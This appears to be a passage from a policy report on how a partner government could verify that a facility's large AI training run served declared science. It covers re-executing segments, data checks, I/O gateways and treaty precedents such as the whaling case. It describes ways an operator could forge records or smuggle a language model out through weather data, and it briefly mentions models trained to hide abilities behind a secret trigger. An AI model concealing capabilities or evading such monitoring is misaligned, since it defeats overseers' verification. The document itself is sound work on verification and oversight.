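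Laboratories could also store most of their records themselves. Baker and colleagues discuss letting data owners keep their own data and hand it over on request, and exempting owners of small amounts. They have in mind the sensitive data that customers feed into finished models, but the first idea would also suit scientific training. They also suggest deleting data after a short time, perhaps days, but that would not work for a training run because the partner might ask about it months after it ended. A random draw like Dean and Larsen's could decide which laboratories have to produce their files, and the others would only need to have theirs ready.

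For simulations, Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that a program is not AI, including moving it to ordinary processors or letting inspectors analyse the code. When the work is not sensitive, the operator can open its files to the inspectors. Many university groups already publish their code and results, so this would be little extra work for them. A centre that also runs defence simulations would have to keep that work separate from the rest.

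The smallest laboratories may have no scheduler, only a single server that the members share. With eight H100s running day and night, such a laboratory would need five weeks to reach the lower limit in the table and a year to reach the upper one. A notebook with dates, settings and dataset names would probably be enough of a record.

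## How could an inspector test the records without taking the data or the model?

The facility's records could all be false and still agree with one another, since the same people produced them. The partner government would want to test them, but the facility may not want a rival's inspectors to leave with its model or its data. Several proposed tests address this concern by giving inspectors little more than a yes or a no. The best-known test repeats a small part of the declared training.

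### Repeating part of the run

Repeating the whole run would take a lot of compute and prove very little, because training starts from random weights, and a repeat with different starting weights would produce a different model even if the records were accurate. A short stretch of training that starts from the same weights and uses the same data ends with almost the same weights each time, so an inspector can load a checkpoint, repeat the next few steps and compare the result with the operator's next checkpoint. Researchers call this re-execution. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared work ran, so it can't replace re-execution.

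Jia and colleagues proposed such a check, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University applied the idea to rules on large training runs. Under his proposal, chips would securely log values during training for later comparison. Later that year, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud defined a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. Such a proof is closer to what the partner wants to know, because the data largely determine whether a model learns weather or language.

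Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, adapted re-execution to scientific work, in which researchers rarely know the final settings in advance. The researchers experiment freely and then file a full description of one run before they start it. The method relies on hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal the contents. The facility and its partner could proceed as follows:

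1. During training, the facility saves a checkpoint every ten minutes and sends the partner a hash of each one.
2. After the run, the two governments jointly draw random numbers that select some of the ten-minute segments.
3. For each selected segment, the facility loads both checkpoints and the data into a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured. The cluster checks the checkpoints against the hashes.
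4. The cluster repeats the segment and reports whether the result matches.

To measure the match, Nguyen and colleagues use

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the starting weights, w′ the declared final weights and ŵ the final weights that the cluster reached. The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. An honest segment gives a value near zero. If the operator skipped the training and filed the same checkpoint twice, w′ equals w and the error is exactly one.

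If a share s of the segments is false, the chance that a random sample of k segments includes a false one is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k. Catching 95 percent of runs that are one-tenth false therefore takes 29 segments. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled ten, between 31 and 49 percent of such runs passed, against a predicted 35 percent. No run passed when half of it was false. If the facility trained a weather model for three weeks and invented the rest of its sixty-day record, about 65 percent of the record would be false, and a random sample of three segments would have a 96 percent chance of including a false one.

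Repeating 29 ten-minute segments would take about 9,700 chip-hours, or a third of one percent of the facility's total. A trusted cluster of 64 H100s could do this in a week. Storage is a bigger burden. A restartable checkpoint of a ten-billion-parameter model takes about 120 gigabytes, so sixty days of them would fill a petabyte. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this by drawing the sample in stages and letting the operator delete whatever wasn't drawn. But if the total number of draws is fixed, an operator who has seen the last one can cheat safely from then on. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the operator can't use earlier draws to predict later ones.

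These results come from fairly simple forgeries and from networks of at most 500,000 parameters, a twenty-thousandth of the size of the facility's declared model. They still show that ordinary training logs are poor evidence, because none of the statistical detectors did much better than chance when the simulated cheats copied genuine statistics, such as the training error at each step, into the gaps.

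A facility could cheat using only genuine segments. It could train a real weather model for three weeks, release the hashes slowly over eight, and use the other five weeks to train a language model. Every segment would pass. But the cluster can count the operations in each segment as it repeats them, using a profiler or the chip's own counters, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Multiplying by the number of segments gives a measured total for the run, and the compute reconciliation would leave five weeks of chip time unexplained. The operator could try to raise the count by adding useless arithmetic to the program, which Baker and colleagues consider the hardest such trick to counter.

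### Forged records and disguised data

Later research found that a forger can make logs that pass proof-of-learning with less computation than honest training takes. Baker and colleagues therefore ask for two properties. A declaration is faithful if running the declared work gives the declared results, and unique if nobody could practically have produced it without doing that work. Re-running the work tests only whether the declaration is faithful.

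An operator might pad a short record by joining it to the records of an older weather project. Comparing hashes would confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended, so the operator would need one false segment in which the weights jump from one model to the other. An inspector who repeated only a small random sample of segments would probably miss it. The inspector could instead look for the jump by measuring how far the weights moved in every segment. This takes much less computation than repeating them all, but the operator would have to keep every checkpoint.

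Choi and colleagues also have the developer commit in advance to the random seed, the number that generates the random choices in training. If the two governments draw the seed together, the records of an older project won't match it. A model briefly fits the examples it has just seen better than others, so in another of their tests an inspector checks whether a checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the operator says came just before it. Their tests caught all the attacks then known from the proof-of-learning literature, but Baker and colleagues note that experiments on these methods are still limited and that new attacks may appear.

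An operator could also cheat through the program, for instance by having it copy finished weights out of a file labelled as data. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators to divide their code into standard parts that make a prediction, measure the error, calculate corrections and apply them. An inspector could then replace some parts with trusted versions. This should also work for scientific models with unusual designs, such as GraphCast, which learns by the same cycle of prediction and correction as a chatbot.

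A faithful and unique record could still conceal the purpose of the run. Suppose the operator converted text into numbers, stored them in files labelled as pressure readings and trained on those. Every segment would still repeat correctly. Inspectors would have to examine the data, and Baker and colleagues list several ways to do so. They could trace random examples to their place in a public dataset, look for the usual statistical patterns, or measure how well an existing model of the same kind predicts the data. In real proteins, the amino acid leucine is roughly nine times as common as tryptophan. Text written in amino-acid letters would probably have different proportions, and even if a code copied the real ones, a good protein model would still predict the text poorly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an agreement could also limit which subjects the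 data may cover. Such a rule would be easy to apply to a weather archive but hard to apply to a mixture of scientific papers and web pages.

### When honest machines disagree

Computers round nearly every decimal result, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the last digits, and different chips use different orders. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiply the list (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by the list (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), item by item, and add up the products. The exact answer is 0.002. In half precision, NVIDIA's A100 gives 0.0020, but its L40S gives 0. Over many training steps, such differences can lead two honest runs of the same calculation to different results.

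Inspectors could allow some error. Nguyen and colleagues repeated segments of their own training to measure the usual error, then accepted errors up to ten times the largest they saw. For image networks, this tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. With one of the looser settings, a false run passed on a segment in which the operator had computed only the first 35 of 50 steps.

Developers can also make training exactly repeatable. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model using software from their company, Gensyn, that fixes the order of every addition. Anyone can repeat a training step on an ordinary graphics card or a Mac and get the same result to the last bit. But the method ran about five times slower than standard software on the 48 H100s the team used, and the chips averaged about 5 percent of their peak speed. At that rate, a genome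 model of Evo 2's size would need about 12 million chip-hours, more than four times what the facility had.

Badash and colleagues imitate the chip after training, without changing the training itself. They fed carefully chosen numbers to three generations of NVIDIA GPU to work out the order of operations and rounding each one uses, then wrote a program that reproduces their matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. The program matched the GPUs in all 100,000 random tests. It slows the inspector but adds no overhead for the operator. So far it covers only matrix multiplication, and the team has not yet built it into a complete model.

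An approximate match is probably enough to answer the partner's question. Exact repetition matters when someone might plant a hidden behaviour with a handful of examples, but here the suspicion is of five weeks of language training. Repeating a segment of that training on weather data should produce weights far from the declared ones. Finding the same kind of chip may be the harder practical problem. An American inspector checking a facility full of Huawei accelerators would need some of them for the trusted cluster and might not trust them. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the operator's program to run on the inspector's own hardware as a cross-check.

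### Work that nobody declared

Even if every declared segment is genuine, the facility may have trained something else on chips, or at times, that its records leave out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes showing that there is no undeclared work from showing that the declared work follows the rules, and its design addresses only the first. A claim of scientific purpose needs both, because an operator could declare a genuine weather model while hiding a language model, or declare every job when one of them breaks the agreement.

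One design places a gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The gateway computes hashes of all the data that pass through and sends only the hashes to the inspector. An optical splitter on the line to the inspector gives the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator can check that nothing but hashes is leaving. The operator has to keep the original data. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator brings the matching data to a secure site, where the parties check them against the declared work. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. The gateway also releases data on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise send messages through the timing.

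This aims to stop anyone from getting the results of hidden training out of a guarded building. It doesn't prevent the training itself, but a language model that nobody can remove from the building is much less useful. Cankaya and colleagues, who had commercial chatbots in mind, estimate that an operator with 200,000 GPUs could hide about 40 megabits a second in the chatbot's choice of words, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days.

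A weather centre would have different places to hide data. A single global snapshot with 70 variables on the ERA5 grid contains about 73 million numbers. If the operator hid one bit in the last digit of each, 2,200 snapshots, or 37 fifteen-day forecasts at six-hour intervals, could carry a 20-gigabyte language model. Rounding the forecasts before release would remove most of the hidden data.

The training text would also have to enter the facility. Qwen3-8B's 36 trillion training tokens would take up about 144 terabytes at four bytes each, more than the hourly ERA5 archive with 70 variables (about 100 terabytes). The gateway would record this delivery, but not text that was already on the facility's disks when the gateway was installed, so inspectors would first need an inventory of the storage.

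Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They haven't yet tested the design in hardware, and it depends on guards or cameras to rule out other connections, such as a hidden radio link.

Power readings are another way to look for undeclared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a finding that power readings limit hidden computing much more tightly once an inspector can repeat the declared work, presumably because the inspector then knows how much power that work should take. The paper's own monitor compares a chip's electrical current with recordings of declared work, and it could fail without raising any extra alarms when the recordings omitted one kind of declared work. A laboratory that often changes its programs would therefore have to keep supplying new recordings.

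None of these methods covers a site that the inspectors don't know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out training in secret data centres. Finding those depends on intelligence agencies and on records of where chips went after manufacture.

### Testing the finished model

If the facility has a weather model, the inspector can ask it for a forecast. WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark for global weather models, compares forecasts with the weather that followed, often as reconstructed in ERA5. A common score is the root-mean-square error,

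RMSE = √(average of a × (forecast − actual)²)

taken over all grid points, where a corrects for the smaller area of grid cells near the poles. A lower score is better, and the inspector needs only the forecasts to calculate it.

The score would expose a model that can't forecast, but it is weak evidence of how much computing the training took. The largest weather models that Subramanian and colleagues trained performed worse than their own scaling law predicted, so a disappointing score would not prove that the facility lied. A good score is just as ambiguous, because they matched GraphCast with an amount of computing that the facility could do in less than two minutes at 40 percent of peak. An operator could also download a published model and present it as its own. Re-execution prevents this by tying the submitted model to the declared run.

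Protein models have similar tests. ProteinGym, for example, compares a model's predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. But as with ESM-2, a much larger protein model may be hardly any better, so these scores are also weak evidence of the size of the training run.

Baker and colleagues propose a related check on the checkpoints. A model's error normally falls along a smooth curve during training, and an inspector can check whether the saved checkpoints follow it. If a weather model stopped learning after the third week, its curve would be flat from then on. The curve can also flatten in an honestly reported training run that has run out of new data, so the inspector would have to read the curve alongside the list of training data.

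Looking for undeclared language ability is harder, because a weather model doesn't take text as input. An inspector could replace its first and last layers with small new ones for text and train only those layers on ordinary prose. If the network had already learned language, it should predict text much better than a known weather model given the same treatment. Inspectors would first have to try this on known models to learn what results are normal. A dishonest developer might also train the model to hide its ability unless it receives a secret signal. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious training data can plant hidden behaviour that defeats safety tests.

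An operator will naturally submit the weather model and not the language model, so inspectors need the check for undeclared work even if their test of the submitted model is perfect. The result is also valid only for the weights on the day of the test, because anyone who has a protein model can adapt it later.

### A public archive and a drug company's data

An inspector could do more of this without learning secrets for some projects than for others. The table compares a weather model trained on ERA5 with a drug company's model trained on its own laboratory results.

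| | Weather model on ERA5 | Drug company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | public archive | unpublished measurements and compounds |
| Checking the data | compare with the inspector's own copy | trace a sample to laboratory records or outside suppliers |
| Re-execution | possible on the inspector's own computers | only on site or in a trusted cluster |
| Test of the finished model | WeatherBench 2 | public tests may not cover its speciality |
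| Hardest thing to establish | what else the chips did | whether the data are genuine |

For the weather model, the inspector can download the archive and needs only the code, the list of batches and a few checkpoints. If the centre intends to publish the model anyway, it has little to lose by handing them over. However, the claim is so large that the facility would have to name data beyond ERA5, and any private archive would move its case towards the right-hand column.

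The drug company can't give its data to anyone, since even the name of the protein it is working on may be a trade secret. Its model may do badly on public tests for a good reason, such as being trained only on antibodies. The company could offer its own test data, but an inspector would have to take those partly on trust. Laboratory work leaves records that are hard to fake, such as orders for chemicals, instrument files and invoices from contractors. Contractors could confirm a random sample of the measurements, though a determined government might be able to corrupt the contractors too.

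Some of the company's work may be easier to check than its training. Baker and colleagues point out that re-execution also works for programs that analyse many separate items. If the company says that it screened ten million candidate drugs, the trusted cluster could repeat 299 of the screenings, chosen at random. If 1 percent of the results were false, the cluster would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Simulations also save their state at intervals, so an inspector can repeat the stretch between two saved states. The stretch should be short in a weather simulation, because small rounding differences grow quickly in a chaotic system.

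### Keeping the secrets, and what is ready

The simplest way to protect the data is to have inspectors examine it on site. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected country accompany inspectors throughout a visit, and they could do the same in a machine room. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres as "currently deployable", although they need a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a framework whose highest level adds short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and monitoring designed to detect active deception. The framework's developers don't consider that level feasible yet. Inspectors are also the most widely accepted method, included in seven of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, while four include a cryptographic proof of training.

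An inspector could test the records on a trusted cluster that both sides help secure. In the arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, so it knows that the tests run properly. The operator's side controls the space around them, where it blocks cables and radio signals, watches what people carry out and limits how much information leaves. Scher and Thiergart would ideally have the cluster report only whether the declared work is correct, or give short answers to agreed questions, such as what design the model has. The number of questions matters because someone who could ask thousands might slowly work out what the data contain. This requires no new chips, but the parties would still have to build the clusters and agree on the software.

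Confidential Computing, a feature of some recent chips, would do the same job without a separate building. The operator and the inspector each encrypt their data so that only an agreed program on a particular chip can read it. The chip runs the program, keeps the data hidden from both sides and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted the technology in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. It would face much tougher attacks if two rival governments relied on it. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features of this kind. An inspector may also distrust any chip designed or manufactured in the operator's country. If existing chips proved not secure enough, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

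Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until research and infrastructure improve substantially, and the Oxford-led study's estimate of five years of serious effort is consistent with this. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are ready now, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how well they can lie. They could suit scientific projects quite well, because a real weather model is built by a team, often with collaborators elsewhere, and an inspector can ask each person separately what the chips were doing in a given week.

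A weather centre with a small model and public data could therefore pass a convincing test of its declared run with today's tools. The partner would download the archive, choose segments of the run and repeat them on its own machines. A drug company with confidential data would have to let foreign inspectors into its computer room, or wait for the two governments to build a cluster they both trusted.

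## How have other treaties and courts judged claims of scientific purpose?

If the two governments still disagree after the tests, somebody has to judge the facility's explanation on incomplete evidence. Governments have had similar disputes over activities that a treaty generally bans but allows for science. Three relevant cases are a lawsuit over Japanese whaling, the ban on chemical weapons, and the sale of an American supercomputer to India for weather forecasting. None of them involved AI chips, so they apply to accelerators only by analogy.

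### Whaling for science

The whaling convention of 1946 set up a commission of member governments, which adopted a ban on commercial whaling in 1982. Article VIII lets a government issue special permits to its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The ban does not apply to whales killed under such a permit, and the permit holder may sell the meat. Japan began an Antarctic research programme called JARPA in the first season after the ban took effect for Japan. JARPA killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, started in 2005 with larger targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. Its aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, study how whale populations divide into stocks, and improve the method for setting catch limits.

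Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, in 2010, arguing that Japan's whaling research was a disguise for commercial whaling. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the court found by twelve votes to four that Japan's whaling permits were not for purposes of scientific research.

The judges refused to rely on Japan's stated purpose. They read Article VIII as letting a government reject a permit request or set conditions, but held that whether the killing is for science "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". Japan had argued that the court could intervene only if the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted that the decision had to be objectively reasonable.

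The judges then asked whether the programme involved scientific research at all, and if so, whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They did not ask whether those objectives were important, or whether Japan had chosen the best way to pursue them. They also declined to define science. Australia had proposed four criteria: defined questions, appropriate methods, peer review and no harm to whale stocks. The judges thought that these mostly described good research and did not explain what the treaty's words meant.

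Officials' private motives did not matter either. A government may want jobs or whale meat as well as knowledge, but the research aims alone must justify the number of whales it kills, and it may not kill extra whales to pay for the research.

#### Six factors

JARPA II easily passed the first step, because scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data, but it failed the second. The judges looked at six aspects of the programme.

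The judges accepted that researchers sometimes have to kill whales, for example to examine stomach contents. But Japan could not show that it had studied how much other methods, such as satellite tags and small tissue samples, could reduce the killing. When a judge asked for such a study, Japan cited a one-page summary of a 1997 disagreement among scientists and an unpublished 2007 paper about the earlier programme. The paper called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of the research.

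Most of the analysis concerned the sample sizes. Both sides accepted the standard formula that Japan's scientists had used to calculate how many whales they needed. Its result depends on the researchers' choices, such as how small a change they want to detect and how soon. The table shows part of Japan's calculation for one question, whether the pregnancy rate among mature female minke whales is falling from an initial 90 percent.

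| Yearly fall to detect | Whales a year, six-year study | Whales a year, twelve-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

The same formula could justify a sample of 18 whales a year or 1,617, depending on the choices a researcher made. Japan's plan gave little reason for most of its choices, which repeatedly led to a sample of about 850. Australia argued that Japan had picked the total first and fitted the calculations to it, and the judges found that the lack of explanation supported this view.

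The plan was also inconsistent. Japan used a six-year period for minke whales and a twelve-year one for the other two species, although it wanted to study competition among all three. Its scientists had calculated that answering one central question required at least 131 fin and 131 humpback whales a year, but Japan planned to take 50 of each. Even Lars Walløe, the expert Japan called, said its scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly, although he thought the minke figure was of the right magnitude.

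Japan caught far fewer whales than planned. It killed 853 minke whales in the first season, an average of about 450 a season overall, and 103 in 2012–13. Over seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan attributed the shortfall to sabotage by anti-whaling activists and a fire aboard its main ship, and said it had spared the humpbacks at the request of the whaling commission's chair. The judges accepted that sabotage might explain some of the shortfall, but noted that the catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the sabotage. Japan also said that a smaller catch could still give useful results with a longer study or less accuracy. This hurt its case because it suggested that the original target was larger than the research required.

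The judges discussed the other three factors more briefly. The programme had no end date, and the judges said that a time frame with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, one using data from seven whales and the other from two. The researchers had also cooperated little with other scientists studying the Antarctic.

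The head of Japan's fisheries agency had told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that the whaling was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat. But the judges saw no need to decide whether the programme was commercial, because once they had found that the killing was not for science, the ban applied whatever the motive.

#### What carries over to accelerators

The factors translate into questions that a partner government could put to the facility:

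| Factor | Question for the facility | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Did you consider a smaller model, or adapting an existing one? | Partly, since a large training run does no direct harm, as killing does |
| Scale | Why this many parameters, and why so many passes over the data? | Well, because there are formulas and earlier models to compare with |
| Plan against result | Did the run use the chip time in the plan? | Well, though the worry is usually too much use, not too little |
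| Time frame | When does the project end, and when will you review it? | Weakly for a two-month run, better for a centre that retrains every year |
| Output | What forecasts or papers came out of it? | Weakly, because papers come late and a small run could produce them |
| Cooperation | Which outside scientists worked on it? | Partly, since a drug company has good reasons to work alone |

Scale is the most useful factor. The facility used about fifty times the computing that Subramanian and colleagues' scaling law suggests for a weather model the size of the one it trained. It might reply that it trained hundreds of copies to measure uncertainty, just as Japan could reply that it wanted to detect smaller changes. Like Japan, it would then have to explain why it needed that many copies, and preferably show that it had worked out the number before it booked the chips. A partner could also compare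 the new model with the facility's previous one, as the judges compared Japan's two whaling programmes. Japan said its new objectives required more whales, but the judges found that the two programmes had much in common. A facility that says its new weather model needs a hundred times the computing of its last one should be able to say what has changed.

But everyone knew roughly how many whales Japan's ships had killed, and the argument was about whether those killings counted as science. The judgment is therefore useful for deciding whether a treaty permits a facility's declared work. It is much less useful for deciding whether the facility secretly trained a language model, because the judges did not have to look for hidden whaling.

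The case also took almost four years, during which Japan continued to hunt. A two-month training run would end long before a verdict, and whoever ran it could copy the resulting model. The United States and China could not use the same court without a special agreement, because neither currently accepts its general jurisdiction.

The judges ordered Japan to revoke the existing permits and issue no more under JARPA II. They did not rule on future programmes, though they expected Japan to take their reasoning into account. Japan began a smaller Antarctic programme in 2015 and left the convention in 2019. A ruling limited to one training run would likewise leave the operator free to declare another, perhaps with a better plan.

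#### The dissents

The four dissenting judges objected to different parts of the reasoning. Owada (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada*, disagreed with the majority about the convention's basic character and interpretation. According to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, he considered what counts as research to be "a discretionary decision of the granting government". Because states must presume that other states act in good faith, he thought the court should not review the design of Japan's programme.

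Abraham (2014), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham*, agreed with the majority that Australia's definition of science was wrong, but thought the words "for purposes of" required the judges to examine Japan's aims. He also objected to what he saw as a presumption against Japan. A weather group that wastes most of its chip time through bad planning might fail the majority's test, but Abraham's approach would help it because it is still trying to forecast the weather. However, an inspector who followed Abraham would need evidence of intentions, such as internal messages and interviews, which is harder to get from a foreign government than data on chip-hours.

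Yusuf (2014) argued in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf* that "reasonableness" was a standard from outside the treaty. He wanted the judges to measure Japan's conduct against Article VIII, the treaty's filing rule and the commission's guidelines rather than carry out a scientific review. The drafters of a compute agreement could meet this objection by writing the test, and the factors reviewers should consider, into its text.

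The judges found in Japan's favour on one issue, ruling by thirteen votes to three that it had submitted its proposed permits to the commission's scientists for comment, as the convention requires. *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari* disagrees, arguing that Japan complied only in form. Under the majority's ruling, a government could file the right documents and still fail the purpose test. Similarly, an operator could keep complete records and still fail such a test if the run they describe makes no sense.

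### Chemicals in the right types and quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers substances useful in both industry and war. Factories use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, for example, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Article II counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are "consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

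The second half of the rule, on types and quantities, gives inspectors something to check. A defence laboratory that says it is testing gas masks can plausibly keep a few grams of the nerve agent sarin. Five tonnes would be far more than the tests need, and nobody would have to prove the director's intent to reject the explanation. A company that claimed to make fertiliser but stored sarin would fail because of the type of chemical, since making fertiliser doesn't require sarin.

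The convention adds fixed limits to this general rule for the most dangerous chemicals. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most production must take place in a single small facility that the state declares and inspectors visit. Other approved laboratories may make up to 10 kilograms a year for research or medicine. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for these purposes need not declare it, but the ban on weapons still applies.

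A similar rule for chips might permit scientific training if the kind of model and the amount of computing are consistent with the declared science. The facility's transformer would pass on type, because forecasters use such models, but fail on quantity unless the facility could name much more data. A genome model of Evo 2's size would probably pass on both. Shanghai AI Laboratory trained Intern-S1 on trillions of tokens that were only partly scientific, so the model would have trouble passing on type if the lab claimed it was purely a chemistry tool. The rule could also cover new fields without a new list of exemptions.

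Scher and colleagues at MIRI modelled the short-notice "challenge inspections" in their draft agreement on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and cite the convention's 97 declared weapons production facilities as a precedent for requiring all large chip clusters to be declared. For training, however, they chose fixed FLOP limits with exceptions rather than a rule that training must be consistent with a permitted purpose. Such limits can't distinguish a weather model's training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is far more than the ERA5 archive seems able to support, from a protein model's run of the same size, which is normal.

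The chemical rule is harder to apply to computing. Inspectors can take a sample from a tank and identify what is in it, but a finished calculation leaves only the records that someone chose to keep. Chemists also broadly agree on how much nerve agent it takes to test a mask, and that amount changes little over the years. The computing that a scientific model needs depends on its design and the number of trial runs, and it can fall quickly as methods improve, so a technical body would have to publish normal ranges for each field and revise them often. Supervised destruction works for surplus sarin but is less reliable for a model, because its owner can delete one copy and keep another.

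### A weather computer for India

In the 1980s, India asked to buy a two-processor Cray X-MP, an American supercomputer, to improve its forecasts of the monsoon, on which much of its farming depends. US officials worried that the machine could also help design nuclear weapons, since both tasks involve simulating how fluids and heat move. After long negotiations, the US government approved the sale of a one-processor model instead, and the weather service in New Delhi began using it around 1989. The terms restricted the computer to weather and related agricultural research and limited who could use it.

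The Americans sized the computer to fit the declared purpose. A machine sized for forecasting has less spare capacity for anything else, and limiting capacity before delivery is easier than monitoring use afterwards. For accelerators, a supplier or cloud company could allocate only the number of chips that the research plan justifies. If the facility's weather project needs 7,000 chip-hours, there is little reason to give it 2.88 million. A list of approved users would also be easy to adopt.

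In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that checks on exported high-performance computers were weak. Inspections after delivery usually confirmed where a computer was, but not what it was used for. Officials from Department of Energy laboratories told the auditors that a user could easily hide the real work and that the inspectors lacked the training to notice. Specialists could have examined the computer's internal data, but that would have been expensive and intrusive. The auditors also found that the government made limited efforts to check whether buyers followed the conditions on their licences, and relied mostly on exporters to do so.

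That weakness would be much worse with accelerators. India's weather computer was one large machine in a known room, while a modern data centre holds thousands of chips that can switch from weather models to language models in minutes. Inspectors now have better tools, including the chips' own counters and the possibility of repeating part of a run. But confirming where the chips are would still be little evidence that they are being used for the claimed science.

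The United States also had leverage as the seller, because it could refuse the sale, offer a smaller machine or withhold spare parts and support. The partner government in the invented case has no such leverage over chips the facility already owns, unless that government's companies made them. In an agreement between equals, the duty to allow inspections would have to come from the treaty, and would presumably apply to both sides.

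### Who has to prove what

When the evidence doesn't settle whether a facility broke the rules, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. A facility with missing records wins if the partner has to prove a violation, but loses if it has to prove its own innocence.

In an ordinary lawsuit, the side that makes an accusation must prove it. The International Court of Justice instead said it would look to Japan, which had issued the permits, to explain the objective basis for its decision. Owada saw this as reversing the burden of proof. A reply on Völkerrechtsblog was more cautious about that criticism but accepted that the judges could have explained the step better, and a rejoinder there called their reasons too obscure for such an important decision.

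The judges asked Japan to explain why it needed 850 minke whales, not to prove that it had no commercial motive, which would have been almost impossible. They acknowledged that a lack of transparency does not by itself show that a decision lacked scientific justification. But they expected enough evidence to understand why Japan had not chosen a much smaller number, and Japan did not provide it. Australia had brought documents and expert witnesses, and the judges noted that Japan did not refute one expert's testimony that a smaller catch would give nearly the same accuracy.

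A compute agreement could divide the work in a similar way. The partner would first have to identify a specific discrepancy, such as a total of 4 × 10^24 FLOP beside a data archive that seems able to support less than a tenth of it, so that a government could not harass a rival by demanding explanations for every project. The facility would then have to explain the discrepancy, because only it has the logs, the code and the staff who remember the work. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that faces a challenge inspection has a comparable duty to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. If it denies full access to a place, it must try to resolve the concern in some other way.

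An international court decided whether Japan's whaling was scientific, so neither Japan nor its accuser, Australia, had the final say. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors from either the United States or China can refuse to approve a run, so a rival could be both accuser and judge. An outside panel of scientists might be fairer, but each government would need to trust it with sensitive information.

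#### The presumption in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues go much further than the court did. Under Article II(2)(a) of their draft, AI development that breaks the training limits without explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Article I forbids states to seek superintelligence, but a state's aim is hard to prove. With the presumption, the other parties need to show only that the training run exceeded the limits and lacked permission.

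The drafters defend this kind of strictness by arguing that a single country building superintelligence could cause human extinction, so it must not happen "even once". On that view, wrongly accusing a weather centre is a much smaller mistake than believing a false excuse. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller or further away would weigh the two mistakes differently.

The presumption also gives operators less reason to falsely label prohibited runs as science. If a plausible explanation could excuse a prohibited run, operators would have a reason to train first and explain later. Under the draft, a scientist with a legitimate need has to ask for a carve-out before starting.

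However, the motive presumed under Article II(2)(a) of the MIRI draft may be plainly false. If the facility really did train an oversized weather model, anyone could inspect the model and see that it forecasts the weather, but the treaty would still class the project as an attempt to build superintelligence, with no procedure for rebutting this. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a company can argue that its model is less capable than its size suggests. The judges in the whaling case presumed nothing about motive. They decided that the exception for science did not apply, so the general ban did. The MIRI draft could also drop its presumption, since Article IV already prohibits the training run.

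#### Poor records and guilty ones

The presumption concerns only the aim of a run that exceeded the limits, and somebody still has to show that the run took place. Critics could object that such a rule punishes bad record-keeping, but a laboratory that trained a small model and lost its notes has not broken the limits.

Missing notes can make it impossible to tell honest work from a hidden run. In the earlier reconciliation example, an honest genome project left 1.3 million chip-hours unexplained, and without a log of the team's trial runs, that gap would look just like a hidden run. The draft is also unclear about smaller runs. A university group that miscounts and trains at 2 × 10^22 FLOP without approval has broken the reporting rule, but it may or may not have violated "the limits" in the sense of Article II. It would be strange to presume that such a group was building superintelligence.

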